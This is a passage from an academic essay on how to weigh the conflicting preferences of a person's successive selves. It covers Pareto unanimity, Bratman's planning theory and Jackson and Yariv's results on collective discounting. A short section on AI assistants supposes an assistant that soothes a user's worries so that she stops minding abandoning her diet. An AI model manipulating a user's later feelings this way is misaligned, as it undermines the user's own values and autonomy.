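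Bernheim and Rangel show that this restricted test is equivalent to a cautious form of the Pareto principle, which accepts a result only if it would pass no matter how later selves felt about the past. In ordinary decisions about how to spread spending over time, only the first self's favourite passes. We don't know how later selves feel about the past, and they might be glad of anything the first self did, so we can't rely on their objections. But which self comes first depends on where the analysis starts. If it started on Thursday, when no pleasure was on offer, complete abstinence would pass as well, because Thursday's self prefers it.

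Whether past selves should have a vote on what happens after them is a separate question. Under the Pareto principle, every self with a vote has a veto. If Hare's boyhood self counts, his wish to drive engines blocks the conclusion that the doctorate is better, even though every adult Hare thinks it is. Pettigrew can give the boy a very small weight, which the Pareto principle doesn't allow.

If past selves don't count, a new unanimous verdict can appear just because a dissenting self is now in the past. Suppose Fernando wants to pledge part of his pension to charity, but his retired selves will want the money for his children. His selves disagree while he is still working. Once he retires, all the remaining selves agree that the children should have the money, although no self has changed its ranking. Dropping past selves can never reverse a unanimous verdict, because the remaining selves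 still share it. But it can remove every objection to breaking a commitment, which is what the younger self feared. The unanimity principle suits past selves badly because it must either give them a veto or ignore them.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Even complete agreement may carry little weight if the selves have conflicting reasons for it. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer, faster-changing neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge only to add a little convenience. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and thinks it gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the starker example of two sides that agree to go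 to war because both are confident.

Pettigrew's numerical example of a couple choosing a restaurant works equally well for two selves. Suppose a woman must book restaurant a or restaurant b for a dinner in December. Both will serve fish if the market has any that day, and meat otherwise. In January she thinks fish is unlikely, and in June she thinks it is very likely. Her tastes have also changed. The scores are on a common scale.

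| | Chance of fish | a with fish | a with meat | b with fish | b with meat | Expected score of a | Expected score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| June | 90% | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Beliefs and values averaged separately | 50% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

Both selves prefer option *a* to option *b*. One way to combine their preferences, which economists call the *ex ante* method, is to average the selves' expected scores. This gives scores of 2.9 for *a* and 2.4 for *b*, and it can never reverse a unanimous preference. The *ex post* method averages the selves' beliefs and values separately, then calculates expected scores from those averages. This gives 2.5 for *a* and 4 for *b*, although neither self prefers *b*.

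The reversal occurs because January's self would love the fish at b but doesn't expect it, while June's self expects fish but doesn't much like it there. Averaging their beliefs and values combines some of June's confidence with some of January's enthusiasm, which puts b ahead. The weights don't have to be equal, since b stays ahead if January's self gets anything from 11% to 97% of the weight on both beliefs and values.

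The agreement on a is also fragile. January's self would prefer a only if the chance of fish were below one in eight, and June's self only if it were above one half, so no single estimate would lead both to choose a. Once they know what the market has, they are certain to disagree, because January's self prefers b if it is fish and a if it is meat, while June's self prefers the opposite.

Pettigrew concludes that a person need not follow a preference just because all their selves share it. In his view, beliefs and values are the reasons for a preference, and when we know those reasons we should combine them instead of the preferences. Two selves who agree on a preference for opposite reasons agree only superficially. This argument depends on treating beliefs and values as real states of mind. Some theorists regard them as just a convenient way to describe a pattern of preferences, so on their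 view there are no separate reasons behind the agreement to examine.

For successive selves, Pettigrew averages only the values and uses the present self's beliefs, provided they are rational. In this example the result is the same. With January's beliefs, b scores 2 and a scores 1.7, and with June's beliefs, b scores 6 and a scores 3.3. Under his method she should choose b whether she books in January or in June, though she prefers a in both months.

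The Pareto principle also conflicts with the requirement that the overall ranking make sense as one person's. Mongin describes his theorem about people who differ in both beliefs and values. If their overall ranking must also come from a single set of probabilities and a single set of values, then under some technical conditions, respecting every unanimous strict preference forces the group to adopt one member's probabilities or one member's values. A related conflict arises among selves who discount the future at different rates.

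One repair is to apply the principle only where people agree for the same reasons. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* restricts it to choices that depend only on beliefs everyone shares, and shows that a group can then average its members' beliefs and values separately. The woman's selves agree on *a*, but the restricted principle doesn't apply because they disagree about the fish. Restricting the principle may not be enough for people who can't give exact probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that even if everyone has the same set of possible probabilities, a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting their tastes.

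Mongin also doubts that shared reasons always suffice. Suppose two people take turns drawing a ball from an urn in which nearly all the balls are black, and each puts the ball back without showing it to the other. Both draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so both think it likely that exactly one of them drew white. An observer who hears both opinions can work out that both drew white, and should reject the view they share. The problem disappears if the two exchange opinions. Memory lets successive selves do something like this, but only in one direction, because an earlier self can't know what a later one will learn.

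### What it takes to override every self

Even if an agreement among the selves need not bind the person, it doesn't follow that the person should do the opposite. In Mongin's view, spurious unanimity commits an observer to neither the shared preference nor the opposite one. Pettigrew goes further, since by his method the woman should book b.

Defenders of the Pareto principle can reply that overriding all of a person's selves needs a stronger justification than overriding some of them. When a rule favors June over January, at least one self gets what it wants. Booking b in advance goes against both, and the dinner is for nobody else. Pettigrew's own concern that no self should have a complaint seems to support this reply, because neither self can complain on the basis of what it now believes and wants if the woman books a, whereas both can if she books b.

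The justification is weaker still if the method's result depends on how we describe the options. Pettigrew takes this objection from the philosopher Matthias Hild and illustrates it with a couple deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which could be a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. One of them would score the biography 3 and the drama −5, and is 75% confident that the film is the biography. The other has the opposite tastes and is 75% confident that it is the drama. For each of them, going to the cinema has an expected score of 1, against 0 for staying at home. If we describe the outcome as "seeing *Washington*", their average score is 1 and they should go. If we describe it as "seeing the biography" or "seeing the drama", their average score for either is −1 and they should stay at home.

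Pettigrew answers that we should use a description detailed enough to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Adding more detail wouldn't change the verdict, because none of those selves cares about it. This removes the inconsistency in principle, but a person of 20 may have no idea what would matter to them at 60, and so can't tell whether the description is detailed enough. That uncertainty seems a poor reason to reject something that all of their selves want.

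The case for overriding agreement is much stronger when one self has learned more. If June's estimate of the chance of fish is better because she has since spoken to the fishmonger, January's preference for a rested on outdated information. With a 90% chance of fish, b scores 9.1 on January's tastes and a scores 2.9. Correcting January's belief doesn't overrule her values, and it reveals that the two selves disagree, since January's tastes strongly favour b and June's mildly favour a. If neither self is better informed, and the woman can't find out more before she has to book, it is harder to see who would be entitled to tell both selves that they are wrong.

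## Governing oneself by plans instead of votes, from 1987

The rules considered so far treat a life as a series of selves with separate rankings. Some philosophers reject this and think a person is one agent who makes plans and carries them out over time. They think this agent, rather than an electorate of selves, should manage conflicts between earlier and later wishes.

### One body and one life

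The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defended such a view in reply to Parfit, who had argued that no deep fact makes someone the same person throughout life. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), she grants this for the sake of argument but holds that people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent.

She first asks what makes someone one person at a single moment, when they have many desires at once. After surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of one patient's brain, one of his hands pushed at his wife while the other tried to hug her. If the two halves disagree and each sends its own orders to the limbs, neither achieves anything. Because they share one body, they have to agree somehow. People also deliberate. They look for reasons to act on one of their desires rather than waiting to see which turns out strongest, and they regard the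 choice as their own.

One body could still contain a series of agents, each unified only for a moment. But most of what people choose takes time. A career, a friendship or a diet makes sense only if someone carries it on. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual view that we lead one life because we are one person.

Korsgaard thinks it is misleading even to say that successive selves need each other's cooperation. This assumes that the present self already has reasons of its own and then needs a reason to cooperate with later selves. If Alice buys vegetables in January because she wants to be well by summer, her reason already involves her summer self. This challenges the idea of a profile, which lists a ranking for each time-slice as if each could have one independently of the others.

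The argument works better for shared projects than for disagreements. As a teenager, Blandine practised her instruments for the sake of a future as a musician, but that didn't make her later self want to play. The need to act as one agent also doesn't determine how to decide. Korsgaard compares a person to a state. People with a common history and territory form a nation, but they become a state only when they adopt some way of resolving conflicts and making decisions. Voting is one such way, so someone could accept Korsgaard's whole argument and still settle disagreements between selves by majority. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly 2008) argues more broadly that Kantian replies to Parfit like Korsgaard's fail.

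Korsgaard does consider how each change of preference came about, which a profile leaves out. She thinks people can change drastically and remain themselves if they brought the change about, but not if outside forces imposed it. A coward who takes a drug because she sincerely wants to be brave is still the author of her courage. She would not be if a surgeon had secretly altered her character, even if she ended up with the same preferences. Blandine's case is less clear because, as Pettigrew describes it, none of her choices caused her values to change. For Korsgaard, Blandine could still make the new values her own by reflecting on and endorsing them.

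### How a plan shapes later choices

The philosopher Michael Bratman described in detail how people keep their lives coherent over time in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), and summarised his account in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992). He asks why people form intentions about the future when they could decide what to do as each situation arises. One reason is that people often lack time to deliberate when they have to act. The other is that they need to coordinate what they do at different times, and with other people.

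In Bratman's example, he is away from home and intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This plan is partial because he hasn't yet decided how to get to the airport, and it will fail unless he does. His other plans limit his options. He is meeting an old friend on Sunday afternoon, so he rules out the afternoon limousine. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and comfort against cost. Social choice theory usually starts from a fixed list of options, whereas a planner's list depends on what they have already decided.

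Plans are of little use to someone who constantly reconsiders them. Suppose Bratman has decided to go to the theatre and learns on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. He would enjoy the quartet 3 units more, so he would switch if he reconsidered. But reconsidering would take time and disrupt his arrangements, a loss of 5 units, so he does better to keep to his plan.

A person can't work out on the spot whether to reconsider a plan without already starting to reconsider it. People rely instead on habits about when to stop and think, which Bratman judges by their long-term results. He concludes that it is often reasonable to carry out an intention that one would reasonably have dropped after further thought.

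In these examples, only the person's beliefs change. Bratman needed further arguments for cases where preferences change as well.

### Policies and regret

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, considers someone who values both pleasant dinners and productive work afterwards. She can work productively after one glass of wine, but not after two. As a general pattern, she prefers to stop at one glass, but in the middle of dinner she often prefers to have a second, just this once. If rationality means acting on one's ranking of the options at the time, she should drink it.

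Bratman offers two arguments for sticking to one glass. The first is about which of her attitudes represents where she stands. He holds that valuing something means having a policy of counting it as a reason when deciding what to do. At dinner she gives the second glass extra weight, but only for this decision, while her one-glass policy guides her conduct over many evenings. Because her agency extends over time, Bratman thinks the policy has the stronger claim to represent her. This argument works when a lasting policy conflicts with a brief exception. It is less helpful for Blandine, whose devotion to music organised years of her life and whose devotion to physics may do the same.

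The second argument relies on how she will look back on the choice. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), Bratman had proposed what he calls a no-regret condition. A person who forms an intention must expect two things:

1. If I follow through, I won't regret it.
2. If I don't follow through, I will regret it.

The one-glass policy meets both conditions, because the next morning she would be glad to have kept to it and sorry to have broken it. Bratman thinks a planner normally identifies with how she will see things later, so she can discount a passing preference she expects to regret acting on.

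The condition also explains when to abandon a plan. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a day or two. The money arrives in the morning whether or not you later drink. By noon you would gain nothing by drinking and would regret it if you did, so the plan fails both parts of the condition.

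Bratman holds that a person's present ranking normally overrides an earlier plan, but that expected regret can cancel this priority. This is close to a vote, though he doesn't present it as one. We could turn his view into a strict rule for choosing whether to keep or drop a plan.

| Self who must act prefers to | Later self will be glad if she | Result |
|---|---|---|
| keep it | kept it | keep it |
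| keep it | dropped it | keep it |
| drop it | kept it | keep it |
| drop it | dropped it | drop it |

If the self who made the plan counts as one vote for keeping it, every row matches a majority vote among the three selves. The woman at dinner is outvoted by her earlier and later selves, as in the third row. The toxin case belongs in the fourth row. With only two options and three selves, the planner's rule and the voter's rule can give the same results, though their justifications are very different.

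The condition is too generous. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, changes the toxin case by adding an important lecture the following afternoon. The toxin won't take effect until that night, but thinking again about whether to drink it would ruin your preparation for the lecture, which would be worse for you than being ill. Now you would not regret drinking without further thought, and you would regret reopening the question. The plan passes both parts of the condition, yet Hinchman argues that you still couldn't form the intention to drink. You would lack regret because you had avoided a distraction, not because of anything to do with the toxin. He thinks that to form an intention, you must expect to be reasonable in doing specifically what you planned. For him, following through on an intention means trusting the self who formed it, and here that trust would be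 misplaced.

The reason for a person's lack of regret also matters when others can influence how that person later feels. Final Alice doesn't regret abandoning her diet because her assistant soothed her worries, so the original plan fails the second part of the condition. An assistant that could reliably shape its user's later feelings could make abandoning almost any plan look like a good decision.

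### What planning does to a cycle

The woman choosing between professions A, B and C ranked them ABC, then BCA, then CAB. Suppose she starts with A but will hold a new majority vote whenever she thinks of an alternative. C beats A, so she moves to C. Then B beats C, and A beats B, which brings her back to A. She could keep switching indefinitely. If instead she settles on A and doesn't reopen the question, she stays in A.

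Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, calls this kind of switching "shuffling". His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French, and who thinks neither duty outweighs the other. If he decides to stay and then changes his mind, each decision expresses something he values, so he governs himself at both times. But he has not governed himself over time, or has done so to a lesser degree, because his later decision doesn't continue the earlier one.

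Bratman supports this with an analogy to people acting together. When two people share a project, each intends that they complete it partly through the other's intentions, and each tries to make their own detailed plans fit the other's. Someone who prepares in the morning for an evening interview has a similar relation to their later self, who will answer the questions. Influence runs only forwards in time, as it does among the generations who build a cathedral. Bratman rejects the idea that the selves strike a bargain, because the earlier self won't be around to respond if the later one breaks it.

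Planning stops the shuffling, but the result depends on where the person starts. These three lives contain the same rankings for the same lengths of time.

| Order of the rankings | Majority vote | Plan made by the first self |
|---|---|---|
| ABC, BCA, CAB | cycle | A |
| BCA, CAB, ABC | cycle | B |
| CAB, ABC, BCA | cycle | C |

This dependence on the starting point is easier to accept in a cycle, where every option loses to another and the votes don't favour any of them. It does more harm if a compromise, such as profession D with its negotiable hours, beats all three. A woman who settled on A before she heard of D would miss out on D, even though two of her three selves prefer it.

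It is less clear that Bratman's theory tells her middle self to stay in A. The young man has no settled ranking of his two duties, whereas her middle self ranks A last. If a present ranking normally overrides a plan, she has reason to stay in A only if she expects to regret leaving. Her late self prefers A to B but C to A, so she would later be glad to have resisted B and sorry to have resisted C. The plan therefore holds against B but not against C, just as A beats B and loses to C in the majority votes.

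So she ends the cycle by settling the question, not by anticipating regret, and she needs a reason not to reopen it. That reason could be the cost of retraining or a belief that the professions are too different to compare. Planning helps least when someone's later selves clearly and lastingly want something else and she could easily change course.

Planning is more useful to the woman whose preference between music and physics switches every year. It lets her follow the choice she made at 20 without anyone enforcing it, because at 21 she can see that abandoning it would leave every later self worse off.

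### Whether a past plan has any authority

One objection is that planning seems to create reasons from nothing, which philosophers call bootstrapping. If deciding to do something gave a person a reason to do it, they could make a foolish act sensible just by deciding on it. Bratman replies that a past intention adds no new reason. It only puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change it, provided the person has no cause to distrust how they formed it. Carrying out a plan often does create ordinary reasons to continue, as when someone buys a nonrefundable plane ticket.

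Stable plans are useful in general, but it doesn't follow that keeping a particular plan is useful once someone has reconsidered and found a better option. Bratman takes this problem seriously and compares blind loyalty to a policy with what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule worship".

In his later work, including the 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman relies more on the idea that people want to govern their own lives over time. If someone who wants this resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, she has a reason to keep the resolution that night, even if she would then like several more. The philosopher Niko Kolodny had worried that consistency for its own sake is mere "psychic tidiness". Bratman answers that self-governance is worth wanting in a way that tidiness isn't. Other concerns can still outweigh the wish for it, and in *Rational Planning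 Agency* (Bratman, 2017) he calls the resulting commitment to past plans only a "modest plan conservatism".

Hedden, who defended time-slice rationality in 2015, denies that a past plan has even this much authority in itself. He holds that every requirement of rationality concerns a person's attitudes at a single time. People's beliefs about their own attitudes at other times should affect them just as their beliefs about other people's attitudes do. Alice's January plan might therefore be good evidence about her health, as a friend's advice might be. It might also have changed her circumstances, for example if she paid for a year of salads. But it doesn't bind her in June merely because she made it. On this view, the young man who changes his mind has made no mistake, since both of his choices were permissible.

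Bratman's later position is closer to Hedden's than it first appears, because it says a past plan has force only through something the person wants now. They still disagree about people who don't care whether they govern themselves over time. Bratman thinks anyone who can govern themselves this way is under some rational pressure to want to. Hedden recognises no rational requirements that connect different times, so he can regard people who don't care as fully rational. Hedden's view seems more plausible for someone who likes to improvise and accepts the drawbacks. But most people have projects they want to finish, and for them the disagreement makes little practical difference.

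Planning can also entrench decisions that people made under bad conditions. Suppose a woman commits herself at 18 to the only career her family will allow. Each year she acquires more training, colleagues and debts that make it harder to leave. Bratman's burden of proof lapses if she distrusts the way she formed the plan, but her upbringing may have left her with no such doubts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. If hers have adapted, she may look back without regret, and the no-regret condition will not reveal the problem. A vote would do no better if the same conditions had shaped every self. But if her later selves came to object, they could outvote the 18-year-old, whereas a habit of not reopening the question might keep them from considering it.

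### Plans as a rule that favours earlier selves

Planning gives weight only to what an earlier self decided, whereas a dictatorship of that self would copy its ranking and so give weight to all its preferences. The two can look alike because the first self to settle a question often settles it for good. As a boy, Hare wanted to drive engines, but wanting to was not the same as planning to, so he had no plan to carry out when he was offered his doctorate.

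Plans also allow later selves to make changes. Bratman describes someone who plans to earn a law degree and later switches from criminal law to tort law, revising the details but keeping the larger plan. The later self can drop even the larger plan if the case against it is strong enough. Planning resembles voting rules that require a challenger to win 64% of the vote, because both favor whatever is already in place.

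Planning offers much less guidance on which plan to adopt in the first place. When Fernando considers his irrevocable pledge to charity, he has no earlier plan to follow, so he still has to decide how much the wishes of his retired self should count. Pettigrew tries to answer that question with weights. The no-regret condition shows only that an ordinary intention to give the money away would be unreliable. Fernando expects to want the money for his children when he retires, so he would probably regret the intention and couldn't rely on himself to carry it out unless he had made the binding pledge.

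Bratman wouldn't count that pledge as self-governance at the time it takes effect. He says the same of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the sirens' call. Ulysses managed his later self by making self-governance impossible when the sirens called. A planner, by contrast, must still be able to endorse the plan when the time comes to act. A person must therefore still weigh one self against another before making a long commitment. Planning mainly spares them from doing so again every time their preferences shift.

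### Plans and AI assistants

Drawing on Korsgaard, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject aligning an AI system with the combined preferences of a user's time-slices. They object that this raises difficult questions about how to weight past, present and future selves, and that it ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person and not just a collection of conscious moments. The second objection is fair against a method that treats Alice in January and Alice in June as strangers. But a unified person can still have conflicting wishes, and the assistant can't decide which request to follow just by knowing that both came from Alice.

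Their alternative is to align assistants with a shared ideal of what a good assistant does. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows a person's preferences for certain, and when a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know the best answer. It recognises that someone's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and it lets those values change through reflection and exploration without manipulating them. In Alice's case, this ideal clearly rules out soothing her until she no longer minds eating badly. It gives less clear guidance about the burger, since respect for her values favours following her January instruction, while respect for her autonomy favours letting her order.

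An assistant would also need a way to represent commitments that extend over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the standard reward function can't express them, because it scores each situation without regard to what came before. If Alice has resolved to eat fast food at most once a week, whether tonight's burger breaks her rule depends on what she has eaten in the past week. They suggest representations that track sequences of events, such as temporal logics.

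In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman had already conjectured that the designers of an artificial planner could judge its habits purely by their overall results, a standard he thinks is too simple for reflective people. A designer might then build a machine that keeps to a plan even when dropping it would be better. But this proposal concerns a machine's own plans, whereas an assistant has to decide how firmly to hold someone else to theirs.

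Alice's instruction to refuse her future requests is more like Ulysses's order to his crew than a diet she keeps up herself. If the assistant refuses, it carries out her plan without her using any willpower. It could instead remind her what she asked for in January and why, then let her choose. She could then keep the plan herself, but the assistant would be disregarding her instruction, and she may have asked for a refusal because she knew reminders don't work on her.

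## Selves who discount the future differently, from 2005

Alice in January and Alice in June disagree about what she should eat. In other conflicts, the parties agree on what is good but differ in how long they will wait for it. They can measure benefits on a common scale and add them up, which makes these conflicts look easier to settle. But the total can favour different options at different times even when none of the parties has changed.

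Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of Constantine and Patience, who get the same enjoyment as each other from any given thing and choose the option with the higher combined value. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5, so a benefit one period away counts for half its value. Patience's is 0.8.

Suppose Constantine and Patience can each have 10 units of benefit now or 15 in the next period. Having 10 now is worth 20 in total. Waiting for 15 is worth 7.5 to Constantine and 12 to Patience, or 19.5 in total, so they take the 10. Now suppose both options come one period later. The 10 units are worth 5 + 8 = 13, and the 15 units are worth 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. If they add up the values again when the 10 units become available, they will take those instead.

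In both choices, Constantine prefers the 10 and Patience prefers the 15, but the delay changes how much each of them has at stake. In the first choice, Constantine loses 2.5 units by waiting and Patience gains 2. In the postponed choice, Constantine loses 1.25 and Patience gains 1.6. Each period of delay halves Constantine's stake but reduces Patience's by only a fifth.

### Why the total becomes more patient

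If the parties have weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and discount factors δ₁, δ₂ and so on, then together they give a benefit t periods away the weight

w₁δ₁ᵗ + w₂δ₂ᵗ + …

The group's discount factor between one period and the next is the later period's weight divided by the earlier period's weight. When Constantine and Patience count equally, this factor rises as the two periods move further into the future.

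| Between periods | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 5 and 6 | 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint discount factor | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The pair prefer 15 units to 10 units one period sooner only if their joint discount factor is above two-thirds. It is below two-thirds between periods 0 and 1 and above it from then on. Each figure in the table is a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.8, and Patience's share of the average grows because the value Constantine places on benefits shrinks faster with distance. The initial weights affect only how quickly this happens. Even if Constantine started with 99% of the weight, Patience would have more than half of it for benefits ten periods away.

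Jackson and Yariv prove that a group has a present bias, even if none of its members does, whenever at least two parties with positive weights have different discount factors and all parties get the same enjoyment from each benefit. Postponing two options then never makes the group less patient and sometimes makes it more patient.

If a large group's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit t periods away is 1/(1 + t), which gives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting and often use it to describe impatient individuals.

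Stephen Marglin and Martin Feldstein noticed in the 1960s that a group whose members discount the future differently has no obvious constant discount rate of its own. In 2005, Christian Gollier and Richard Zeckhauser studied how such a group can share resources efficiently. *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) summarises their result as showing that a single representative of the group has a discount rate that falls over time, even if every member's rate is constant. Jackson and Yariv later asked whether a method other than adding up members' utilities could avoid this problem.

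### Why a consistent group needs a dictator

Their theorem concerns a finite group whose members all live through the same stream of benefits. Each member has a constant discount factor between 0 and 1 and always prefers more to less, though some may enjoy a given benefit more than others do. The group evaluates streams with a collective utility function, a formula that gives each stream a score. Jackson and Yariv impose three conditions on it:

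1. Unanimity: this is the Pareto principle, applied to streams.
2. Smoothness: small changes in a stream change the score smoothly. (Technically, the function is twice continuously differentiable.)
3. Time consistency: the ranking of two streams stays the same when we put the same outcome in front of both, and it doesn't depend on periods in which the two streams are identical.

Their version of time consistency therefore includes stationarity. Any function that meets the three conditions must use exactly one member's discount factor. If all the members have different discount factors, the member whose factor is used is a dictator.

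Taking a weighted average, as Pettigrew does to escape Arrow's theorem, doesn't help here. Jackson and Yariv's collective utility function can use all the information about strength of feeling that his average uses, and their theorem still gives a dictator. The theorem also applies to each set of preferences separately, so one can't adapt Little's objection to Arrow and say that a rule for one life needn't also handle other possible lives.

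The proof starts from a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a group meeting the third condition must apply the same discount factor in every period. Suppose Constantine and Patience agree to use the average of their discount factors, 0.65. Someone then offers them a package that gives each of them 41 units now, takes 130 from each in the next period and gives each 100 in the period after that. The numbers are new, but the construction is Jackson and Yariv's.

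| Discount factor | Gain of 41 | Loss of 130 | Gain of 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine, 0.5 | 41 | −65 | 25 | 1 |
| Patience, 0.8 | 41 | −104 | 64 | 1 |
| Average, 0.65 | 41 | −84.5 | 42.25 | −1.25 |

Constantine accepts the package mainly for the immediate gain, and Patience accepts it because the final gain still counts for a lot. With a discount factor of 0.65, the loss in the middle outweighs the two gains combined. The joint formula therefore gives the package a negative value even though both of them want it, which violates unanimity.

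The same construction works against any group discount factor that no member has. The value of such a package, plotted against the discount factor, is a U-shaped curve, and we can choose the amounts so that the value is negative only in a narrow interval around the group's factor. Every member then gains from the package, but the group rejects it. To avoid this, the group must adopt some member's discount factor. A longer version of the argument shows that it must also adopt that member's tastes, unless other members have the same discount factor.

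The problem arises only when there are at least three dates. With only two, Constantine and Patience could use 0.65 without breaking unanimity. The average also works if every option is a single benefit at a single date. If the members had the same discount factor but different tastes, they could average their tastes. The theorem therefore matters for a savings plan or a long course of training, which spread burdens and benefits over many periods, but not for a choice between one treat today and a bigger one tomorrow.

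A group might drop the constant discount factor and choose a weight for each period. If its members have the same tastes, unanimity still requires the group's preferences to be a weighted sum of the members' preferences, so the group has either a dictator or a present bias.

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), the published version of Jackson and Yariv's paper, keeps the theorem. Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) contains a similar one about people who each consume their own goods. There, a planner can respect unanimity and be stationary and consistent only if everyone has the same discount factor. Jackson and Yariv's setting is closer to a single life, since a person's different motives all share the same consumption.

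### Voting between streams

Perhaps the group could vote, and the member with the median discount factor would win. The example below, adapted from Jackson and Yariv, has three voters with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. (Values just inside these extremes give the same result.)

| Stream | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Value to impatient voter | Value to middle voter | Value to patient voter |
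|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late | 11 | 4 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early | 12 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The impatient and patient voters prefer Late to Steady, the middle and patient voters prefer Steady to Early, and the impatient and middle voters prefer Early to Late. Majority preference therefore forms a cycle, although the voters differ only in patience. The impatient voter considers only the first period and the patient voter only the total, while the middle voter also cares about how the benefits are spread. Jackson and Yariv prove that such a group always has a majority cycle over some set of streams unless a majority of its members share one discount factor.

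Restricting the options can prevent this. Suppose the only difference between any two streams is that one has benefits moved later. More patient voters are then more likely to prefer the later stream, so preferences are single-crossing when voters are ordered by patience, and the median voter's ranking wins. Late and Steady don't fit this pattern because turning Steady into Late moves benefits from the middle period to both ends.

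How a group divides up its decisions also matters. Hayashi, Kiguchi and Takeoka (2023), in *Temptation and self-control for the impure benevolent planner*, describe results from the 1990s about voters who decide only how much to save in the current period and vote again in the next. If they all enjoy consumption equally, the savings plan that is best for the voter with the median discount factor wins every vote. A person whose motives differ in patience might therefore avoid cycles by deciding only how much to save this month instead of comparing lifetime plans.

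### Motives at one date and selves at different dates

The voters in these theorems, who may be spouses, committee members or motives within one person, all evaluate the same future from the same date. Jackson and Yariv conclude in an early abstract of *Collective Time Preferences* that someone who contains several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent. If Constantine and Patience are two sides of one woman, the theorem concerns both sides of her at 20, but doesn't directly concern a disagreement between her selves at 20 and 60.

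To apply the theorem to successive selves, we would have to assume that each self evaluates the whole life from the same starting date, including the years before that self exists. The 60-year-old would have to compare the value of pleasure at 20 with that of pleasure at 40. She would also have to discount from age 20, as her younger self does, and so give less weight to a benefit at 60 than to an equal one at 20. But most models assume that a self ignores the past and gives the greatest weight to its own present.

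Some judgements about a life might fit these assumptions. At 20, a woman might think that her twenties should count much more than her fifties, and at 60 she might think that they should have counted only a little more. These would be two opinions about the same stream from the same starting date. But opinions about how to arrange a life are different from the impatience someone feels when a reward is close.

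Successive selves needn't disagree about timing. Suppose a woman has a discount factor of 0.8 throughout her life and always ignores the past. A year from now, everything still ahead of her will be one year closer and will have gained value in the same proportion, so her ranking of the remaining options won't change.

Jackson and Yariv also suggest that their result could explain why individuals show present bias. In some simple laboratory tasks, people choose consistently over time, but models of inconsistent preferences fit their saving and exercise habits well. A person who balances several motives, each with a constant discount factor, could behave this way. Present bias would then result from a compromise, and it would be a mistake to call either the earlier or the later self irrational. Choices alone can't confirm this explanation, because a single motive with hyperbolic discounting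 could produce the same behaviour.

### An experiment in choosing for other people

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people combine the interests of others who differ in patience. Sixty participants at a laboratory in Los Angeles each made 38 choices on behalf of groups of three. The experimenters used tokens of three colours to represent three periods, with no real wait for the money, so that the participants' own impatience would not affect the results. For a group member with a discount factor of 0.9, tokens for the first, second and third periods were worth 1 cent, 0.9 cents and 0.81 cents.

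In one pair of choices, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2 and the second a discount factor of 0.9. The third member always received 80 cents.

| Option | First member | Second member | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens in period 1 | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens in period 2 | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens in period 2 | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens in period 3 | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

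More than a third of the participants took the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later tokens in the second, as someone who maximises the total would. Across all the choices that tested for such reversals, 75% of the participants were present-biased and only one (less than 2%) was consistent. The rest were future-biased or inconsistent in mixed ways.

Jackson and Yariv's 2012 slides mention 96 planners. The published article, *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), again reports that three quarters were present-biased and less than 2% were consistent. About a third chose as though they cared only about the total payoff, and the others also gave some weight to equality.

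The participants normally saw only the payoffs to each member, not the tokens or the discount factors. They could not know that one choice was a postponed version of another, so a reversal did not indicate impatience or weak will. In extra sessions that did show the tokens, people made statistically indistinguishable choices. The experiment is good evidence that people who weigh others' payoffs reasonably will produce the pattern the theory predicts, but much weaker evidence about how someone weighs their own motives, because the participants were dividing money among strangers.

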